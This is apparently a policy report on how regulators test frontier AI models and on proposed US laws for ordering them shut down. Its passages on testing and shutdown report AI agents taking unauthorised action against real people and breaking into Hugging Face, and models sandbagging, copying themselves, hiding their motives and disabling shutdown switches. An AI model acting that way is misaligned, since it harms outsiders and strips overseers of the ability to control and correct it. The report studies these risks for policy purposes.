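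A model that answers exam questions well may still be little help to someone in a laboratory. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps by comparing people who use it with people who don't. AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for a virology experiment. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the other group would have. Because the study was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.9.

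Uplift studies come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they need human volunteers, and producing a feasible plan is still far from building a weapon. The methods are also unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, CAISI's draft guide to such studies, was published only on November 24, 2026, and is open for comment until February.

Testers can assess a model's hacking ability by watching it attempt a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated network that it must break into without human help. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI used it to test Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American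 models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

This is good evidence that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company once somebody had given it a way into the network, but weak evidence about whether it could attack a bank. The Last Ones has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. No model had completed The Last Ones until April of that year. Testers have to keep building harder ranges because a range that every new model solves can't show which of them is the most dangerous.

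A regulator learns less from a failed attack than from a successful one. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time, and a real attacker can try far more than ten times. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and break a task into steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised success on one set of programming tasks by almost 40%. AISI acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do, so a regulator shouldn't treat a low score as proof of safety.

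### How well the safeguards hold

AISI and CAISI usually switch off American models' safeguards before testing the models' hacking abilities. The results show what someone could do with stolen weights or a very good jailbreak. To find out what ordinary users can do, testers also attack the safeguards and record how much effort it takes to get past them.

By late 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems and had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every one it tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months apart from it. At that ratio, a jailbreak that took ten minutes on the weaker model would take nearly seven hours on the stronger one. Both would fail a rule that models must have no jailbreaks, even though the stronger one would deter far more attackers. Kimi K3 was at the weak extreme,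 because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test.

Effort is a useful measure, but it depends on who is trying. Another team may soon find a way the first testers missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

### What a model does without supervision

Tests for loss of control are the least developed. AISI mostly looks for abilities a model would need to escape human control. In simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI also found that models told to do badly on a test could sometimes do so deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. At that point, it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or sandbag.

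These results show what a model is capable of, but not how it would behave. Sandbagging could also distort the other tests, since a model that hid its hacking skills would look safer than it was.

The lack of spontaneous misbehaviour in AISI's tests is less reassuring since August 2026, when AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around October 1, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, so restricting it makes the tests safer but less realistic.

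Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. METR's reviewers could not rule out hidden misalignment in Anthropic's models. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that AI's abilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools.

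A regulator could therefore block a model over its hacking ability with fair confidence in the evidence. To block one over loss of control, it would have to rely mainly on past incidents and its own judgement.

### What the American and British testers can manage

CAISI, now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

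CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. A director hired in April left within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also CAISI's acting director.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had them with OpenAI and Anthropic (Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks". The examples include hacking and biological or chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

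The public sees little of this work. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. CAISI has since released practical guides, but NIST lists 2026 assessments of four models, all Chinese. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how well CAISI tests American models, the ones a US shutdown order could most easily stop.

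CAISI can at least work quickly. It published the Kimi K3 results with AISI on July 23, a week after the model's release and four days before the planned release of its weights. But the assessment was preliminary, based on the cyber range and a set of 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in one piece of software. A week is enough to roughly assess a model's hacking ability, but probably not to run an uplift study.

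CAISI may also be losing its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the findings or soften them to please the industry, though others thought the move could bring CAISI more money and attention. Politicisation is the greater concern for a blocking power, because a developer would have little reason to trust a test run by officials who answered to the people who wanted its model stopped.

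The NSA has more expertise, but its benchmarks are classified. Under the June 2 executive order, its director sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no one outside the agency is responsible for catching errors. It suggests a further assessment by government-funded research centres, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. This would take longer, but it would give officials a second opinion without making the tests public.

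AISI has a much larger budget and publishes more about American models. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI can't compel any company to share a model. In September, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. So a British regulator that relied on AISI's tests could lose its evidence because of a decision in Washington.

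### How bad is a jailbreak?

In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and there was no accepted scale to settle the question. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They modelled it on the system security teams use to rank software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Anthropic's published draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

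Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria. The table applies them to two invented cases. In the mild case, a user gets past the filters and the model points out a common programming mistake. In the severe case, a user gets expert-level help with many kinds of attack, using a method that anyone can find online.

| Criterion | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0, because free tools find the same mistake | 4, because it matches an expert's work and could do severe harm |
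| **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack does it help with? | Not scored | Top score, because it works for many |
| **Ease of use in an attack:** how much effort and skill does it take? | Not scored | Top score, because it works on the first try |
| **Ease of discovery:** how easily can an attacker find the method? | Not scored | Top score, because it is already public |
| **Level** | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

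If assessors give capability gain a zero, they stop scoring, so the mild case stays at CJS-0 even if everyone knows the method. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

A jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero now that every security scanner detects the flaw. Assessors therefore have to know what other tools and models can do at the time they score a jailbreak.

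Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools suits Anthropic, which used the same kind of comparison to defend Fable 5 in June. The draft covers only hacking and sets no level at which a government should withdraw a model.

Nobody seems to have adopted the scale. White House officials discussed a framework of this kind with Anthropic in June, according to a Politico report that The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks* summarises. Anthropic published its version only as an "early draft" and asked for criticism. Wider use would require developers to collect more reports of jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* found that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely.

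### Why most flagged models could be safe

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Imagine that 2 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also, wrongly, 10% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
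| **Safe** | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| **Total** | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flagged models, 98 (about 84%) are safe. The test is still useful, because a flagged model has about a 16% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2% before the test and 0.2% for a model the test clears.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If officials gave the 116 flagged models a different, equally accurate test, it would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous ones and 10 of the 98 safe ones. Most of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. However, the two tests together would miss about four dangerous models instead of two. The second test must also make different mistakes from the first, because repeating the same test with the same weak scaffold would add very little.

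### When blocking is still right

A regulator may be right to block a model that is probably safe, if the possible harm is large enough. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that a block would avert if it is, and *B* the cost of blocking it if it is safe. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, while blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking is therefore the better choice when:

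*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Equivalently, *p* must be greater than *B* / (*H* + *B*). If *H* is 1,000 and *B* is 10, the threshold is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. In the example above, the regulator should block flagged models, even though about 84% of them are safe, and release cleared ones. It should also hold back untested models until it has tested them, because their 2% chance of being dangerous is above the threshold.

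That is a good argument for testing before release, but it depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, an untested model would be well below the threshold for blocking. A model flagged by the test would still have only a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should not block it either.

A short order that officials can easily reverse lowers *B*. Suppose a long block does 10 units of harm if the model is safe, but a two-week suspension does only 1. The threshold for the suspension falls to about 0.1%, so the regulator could suspend the flagged model, which has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, and use the two weeks to run a second test. If that test also flagged the model, the chance would rise to about 7.5%, enough to justify a long block. If it cleared the model, the chance would fall to about 0.1% and the regulator should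 lift the suspension.

The suspension is worthwhile because officials learn something during it and can extend it if they find a danger. If they just waited two weeks and let it lapse, they would avert only two weeks of harm, so *H* would also be much lower.

The rule is easy to abuse because nobody can observe *H*. An official who wanted to stop a model could say that it might cause a catastrophe and set *H* at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. The threshold would fall to about 1 in 100,000. No existing test could show that a model's chance of being dangerous was that low, so the official could block even a model that the test had cleared. Developers can exaggerate too. With *H* at 1,000, a company that persuaded the regulator that a block would cost 1,000 would raise the threshold to 50%.

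Some officials might sincerely believe that *H* is very high. Nobody has seen an AI-assisted pandemic, so past cases can't show how bad one would be. But officials can give evidence for parts of the estimate. An uplift study can measure how much a model helps a novice, and a comparison with other models can show how much of that help is new.

That comparison matters because *H* includes only the harm that a block would avert. AISI found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, blocking a hosted model over its hacking ability may avert only a few months of harm before attackers can download a similar model. An official who claims a high *H* for one company's model should also apply it to a rival's model with the same abilities, or explain the difference.

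## What a shutdown order can and cannot reach

An order to stop a model has to take effect on every computer that runs it. That is fairly easy if the developer keeps all the copies, and impossible if anyone can download one. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a useful example because it specifies what a company must be able to switch off and when an official could make it do so. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026.

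### Which developers the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company has duties only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers that system to others, for instance as a hosted service.
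- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the revenue condition will probably limit the bill mostly to major AI developers and systems builders. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

Both dollar figures could cause problems. Computing gets cheaper, so a model that took $120 million of computing to train would fall below the threshold if prices halved, even though it would be just as dangerous. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so the bill would miss the newest models if "the technology" means a particular model. Congress presumably means a company's large AI systems in general. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to revise the definitions within 90 days and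 then every year, which could fix both problems but would also give officials a lot of say over whom the law covers.

### What would trigger an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
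- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that drew attention to it. DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company's computers have left that environment. Congress could settle the question by specifying that the exemption ends when a test affects outsiders.

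The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic either. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing Fable 5, and neither Anthropic model had escaped anyone's control. Officials who wanted to act would still have needed to use export controls, which the bill does not change.

DHS might be able to respond to misuse only after serious harm. If a model helped a terrorist plan an attack, it would not have disobeyed or deceived anyone, so DHS might have to wait until 10 people were dead. The trigger for loss of control is very sensitive, because the bill sets no minimum amount of harm. An agent that changed a safety setting without permission could qualify even if an engineer changed it back a minute later. The main protection against a drastic response to such a minor fault is a requirement that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the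 incident.

### How an order would work

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and essential services. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

An order could require any measure that a covered company must already be able to take, from suspending particular accounts to shutting down the whole model. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, notify users where it could, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records so that investigators could study what went wrong and the company could restore the model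 after a mistake.

The fine for disobeying an order, up to $20 million a day, would be ruinous for the smallest covered companies, which might earn only about $1.4 million a day from AI. But a company earning $50 billion a year from AI, or about $137 million a day, might rather pay the fine for a while than lose customers to a competitor. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

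A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no date on which an order expires.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If Congress doesn't, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to the fourth-highest post in their leadership and will control the House from January.

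A Senate bill would let companies, not the government, control the kill switch for their AI. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act on September 16, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He worried that an open-ended requirement would affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Kennedy's approach would prevent officials from misusing the switch, but it does nothing about a company that refuses to use it.

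### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was an earlier attempt to impose a similar duty. Before training a model that needed more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and describe in its safety plan when it would use it. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could have gone to court.

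The first version of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the possession of "a person". Developers of open-weight models feared that this included copies on strangers' computers. If so, no developer could have legally published a covered model's weights, because it would have had no way to shut down those copies.

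State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, narrowed the definition of a full shutdown. In the final version, it meant stopping the model's training and turning off any copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. A developer that had published its weights would have had to switch off only its own machines. Some critics still objected, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared someone might shut it down.

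The amendment made the duty possible to meet, but it also meant the law would not have stopped a dangerous open-weight model after its release. Whatever wording it uses, a legislature must either accept that it cannot reach downloaded copies or restrict the release of the weights.

### Where control ends

Even a hosted model often runs in several places, and the developer does not control all of them equally.

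| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer |
| A cloud company that resells access | The cloud company, or the developer if their contract and systems allow it |
| A customer's product | The developer, by refusing the product's requests |
| A closed government network | The agency that runs the network |
| A thief's computers | The thief |
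| Computers with downloaded open weights | Each person who has a copy |

An order works best on the developer's own service, as Anthropic showed in June by taking two models offline within hours. It could fail if the model itself obstructed the shutdown. Semafor reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown switch. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, dismisses rogue-AI scenarios as science fiction but describes one in which the AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch should therefore not depend on the same passwords and software as the model, and staff should have a last resort that the model can't interfere with, such as cutting the power to its machines.

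Switching off a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. If an agent has planted a program on a hospital's computers, that program will keep running after the agent stops. Computer Weekly quotes Marlin, a critic of the bill, warning that a switch must cover everything an agent "can do and touch", not just its reasoning. In practice, the developer would also have to cancel the agent's passwords and payment permissions, and give its records to anyone it might have attacked.

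A shutdown order is harder to apply when a cloud company sells access to another company's model from its own data centres, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude. If the cloud company earned at least $500 million a year from such models, DHS could send it an order directly. Otherwise, DHS would have to rely on the developer, which should ensure in advance that its contract with the cloud company lets it stop the model quickly. SB 1047 would have addressed this more directly by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model.

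When a model is shut down, a customer's product that relies on it normally stops working properly unless the customer has arranged a substitute. TechTarget advises companies to consider government interventions when they negotiate contracts with AI suppliers. A hospital might ask for a guaranteed backup. But the substitute has to be a genuinely different model. If a developer shuts down one version because it deceives its monitors, an earlier version trained the same way may have the same fault.

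Copies of a model inside government may be hard to shut down for both legal and technical reasons. The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders to companies, but not to other departments. Anthropic told a court that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so a developer may be unable to switch off a model on a military network even if it wants to. After Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems. If DHS withdrew a model from the public, the military could therefore keep using it for months, or indefinitely, unless the president ordered otherwise.

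Someone who had stolen a model's weights would ignore an order. Officials could still try to find the computers running the model, and an American cloud company would probably cooperate if the thief was renting its machines. They could do very little about a copy in a country that protected the thief. A company must preserve the weights after a shutdown, and it would have to keep guarding them because they would still be worth stealing.

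Officials have the least control over open weights that people have downloaded. A developer could add code that checks for permission before the model runs, but users could delete that code because the weights work without it. A company that only publishes weights would also probably fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, since it doesn't offer a hosted service and may earn nothing from the model. When DHS updated its definitions, it would have to consider how companies make weights available. It might try to include such a company, but would then face the same problem as SB 1047's first draft. DHS could more usefully send orders to large American companies that host open-weight models for others. Marlin concludes that the bill "controls providers, not crime", and anyone with enough computers could still run a private copy.

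### How long a block can keep an ability from attackers

Blocking a hosted model that people might misuse delays the misuse only until an open-weight model catches up. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For hacking ability, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), similar to the AISI estimate of four to seven months.

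If officials blocked the best hosted model on the day of its release because of its hacking ability, attackers would have to wait six to seven months for an equally good open-weight model, by Epoch's estimate. If officials acted only after an incident, as the AI Kill Switch Act requires, and the model had already been out for two months, the block would delay attackers by only four to five months. The delay would be even shorter if a rival already sold a similar hosted model that officials didn't block.

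These are rough averages, and a block could change the gap. Some developers train their models on the answers of better ones, so blocking the best hosted model might slow them down. But a single strong release could close the gap. Congress could not prevent this just by stopping American developers from publishing weights, because Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

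Even a few months can be valuable, because software companies could use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. They would probably need the blocked model to do this well, so a temporary block is easiest to justify when trusted defenders keep access and have a specific job to finish. Lutnick's order in June initially did roughly the opposite, taking Mythos 5 away from the people using it to repair software.

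The gap matters much less if the hosted model itself is out of control. Officials then want to stop what that system is doing, which is just as urgent even if a similar model is released later. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly targets this danger. A shutdown order is also most likely to work in this case, provided the model has not copied itself elsewhere.

### Could the switch itself cause a disaster?

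Critics warn that attackers could also use a mandatory switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, calls the switch a backdoor, meaning a weakness deliberately built into a system. As banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who could switch off the agents might disrupt all these services at once. The article adds that foreign governments may not want to run American agents that somebody in the United States can turn off.

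The article's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while guaranteeing the government a way to listen. The next year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users get around the government's access and still encrypt their calls. The flaw suggests that, besides giving criminals something to attack, a mandatory control can fail against the people it is meant for. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip threatened people's privacy and a kill switch threatens a service they rely on.

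The backdoor charge is overstated for hosted models. Their developers can already switch them off, and the bill doesn't let DHS do so directly. DHS would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out. But the law would still add some risk, because companies might build faster and more centralised controls to comply, and criminals would have a new kind of official order to forge. Marlin warns that someone might steal the switch, "fake the order, or hold it for ransom".

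A forged order could be convincing. In June, a genuine one arrived late on a Friday afternoon, gave no specific reasons and threatened serious penalties. A company that received a good imitation might well obey before checking that it was real, especially if it faced a fine of $20 million a day. The bill sets no rule for proving that an order is genuine.

Digital signatures would make forgery much harder. Each of the three officials involved in the decision could hold a separate key, and companies could ignore any order that lacks enough signatures. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any one key in a given year, each official has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and these events are independent.

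| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief could forge an order that year | Chance that officials could not sign a real one |
|---|---|---|
| One official's | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two officials' | 0.01% | About 10% |
| Any two of three officials' | About 0.03% | About 0.7% |

Requiring any two of three signatures would protect companies better than a single key, both from criminals and from politically motivated orders. It would give the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence a real part in the decision, whereas the bill requires only that they be consulted. But all three signers serve the same president, so the requirement would protect companies much better from criminals than from political orders. Companies would also need to protect their own side of the system, for instance by having two employees approve any shutdown and keeping a record that neither can alter.

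### Stopping only part of a service

The other reply to the critics is that officials will rarely need to switch everything off. If one customer is using a model to attack a bank, the developer can suspend that customer's account. If the model is dangerous only when it can browse the internet, the developer can remove its browsing tool. Hospitals and power companies could keep a restricted version while other users lost access.

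A company can make such distinctions only if it has prepared for them. Roll Call reported that in June Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so both lost access. This is a good reason to require developers to maintain a range of controls, even if you distrust the officials who might order their use. In an emergency, a developer that can't separate hospitals from its other customers will have to cut off the hospitals too.

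The AI Kill Switch Act encourages graduated measures but does not guarantee them, because DHS only has to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model or disable one of its abilities. DHS must also consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes these rules, but the bill does not repeat that instruction for emergency orders. Congress could improve the bill by requiring the Secretary to explain why a narrower step would not work.

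Partial measures can also fail. If an agent needed two hours to finish an attack, slowing it to a tenth of its speed would give defenders another 18 hours, but the attack would continue. Disabling a model's hacking ability usually means adding filters, which block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. If a model is hiding its actions, its developer may not know which part of the service to stop, so a full shutdown is safer until someone identifies that part.

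Smaller steps are also easier to misuse unnoticed. When Fable 5 disappeared, customers noticed immediately and protested. If officials made a company slow its model by a fifth, many customers would think the product had got worse and try a competitor's. An order to slow a model should therefore come with the same duty to give reasons and the same time limit as an order to switch it off.

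## Who decides, on what proof, and with what appeal: the American bills compared

The main frontier AI bills of late 2026 would all let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who would give the order and what they would have to prove. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until a regulator approved it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without permission but give the government emergency power to stop a model. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside the companies. Anthropic privately circulated a bill that would require the government to go to court before blocking any model.

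### How the FRONTIER Act gained an emergency power

The FRONTIER Act began as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

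*Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the bill's safety requirements as transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. Large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face penalties and injunctions. None of these measures would have let the government stop a dangerous model if its developer had followed the rules.

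That power appeared in the next version, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. In the seven weeks between the two versions, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he saw flaws in it, according to Capitol Releases.

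The July version overrode fewer state laws than the June draft, but the override had no time limit. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this provision targeted.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pushed for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A Senate draft that Stan described in September combined a blocking power with a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It too would have overridden state laws.

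On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that it keeps a power to block dangerous models but leaves stronger state laws in place. It also has no binding federal safety standards, whereas the July version directed the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Obernolte is not formally supporting the revision, though he and Trahan are still talking. Overriding state laws had been one of his main aims, so the bill may have lost its leading Republican by leaving those laws in place.

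### What the July text would make the government prove

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in detail how an emergency power might work. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do at least one of these things:

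- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is less demanding than "imminent" sounds. Only the risk has to be present or impending, not the disaster itself. If a model could help a group build a deadly virus over two years, the risk would exist today even though the deaths would be two years away, so the Secretary could probably act. This makes the power useful against slow dangers, but also easier to apply too broadly.

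The definition could also weaken a defence that Anthropic used in June, when it showed that other companies' models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The bill excludes information that people can get in much the same form from another source, but only if that source is "other than a foundation model". A developer could point to a textbook or an ordinary hacking tool, but not to a rival's AI. The developer might still argue that a rival's model made the help "publicly available", a phrase the bill does not define.

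An order would go through these stages:

1. **Notice.** The Secretary gives the developer a chance to reply and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can restrict the model after a preliminary determination. The order must state its basis and what would end it, and it lapses after 45 days at most.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
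4. **Final order.** The Secretary must make written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making new findings.
5. **Court.** The developer can challenge the final order before a federal judge in Washington.

If the Secretary missed the deadline for deciding after a hearing, the Secretary could not issue a final order, and the provisional order would run out. The Secretary also could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But the bill sets no limit on how many times a final order can be renewed. A provisional order, a final order and three renewals could keep a model offline for 405 days.

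These rules would correct several faults of the June export order, which had no expiry date and no stated conditions for ending it. But the developer's appeal is weak at first. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, and courts may review a provisional order only to decide whether the law itself, or the Secretary's role under it, is unconstitutional. A claim that a particular order punished a developer for criticising the president does not clearly fit either ground. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end before any judge was allowed to consider the evidence.

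Even when a developer got to court, the judge would ask only whether the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Courts commonly review agencies under this standard, which resolves many doubts in officials' favor. A judge who thought the model was probably safe might still uphold a reasonable decision to block it.

The bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has already published methods for judging the danger. A Secretary who never published any methods would never have to prepare an assessment. Congress could close this gap by requiring CAISI to test the model during the 45 days.

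The July text also tries to stop officials from using other laws to get around these limits. It would be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over a violation. The wording is broad enough that it might even cover informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. But the rule covers only restrictions based on that risk, so a future Secretary could avoid it by saying that an export order was about foreign spies.

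### Licences, resident testers and a court order

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which private evaluators test the models. Licensing matters most when the tests are inconclusive. If evaluators found signs of danger but could not say how serious they were, a regulator under the MONITOR Act could block the model's release by withholding approval, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the developer release it unless the Secretary had enough evidence to act.

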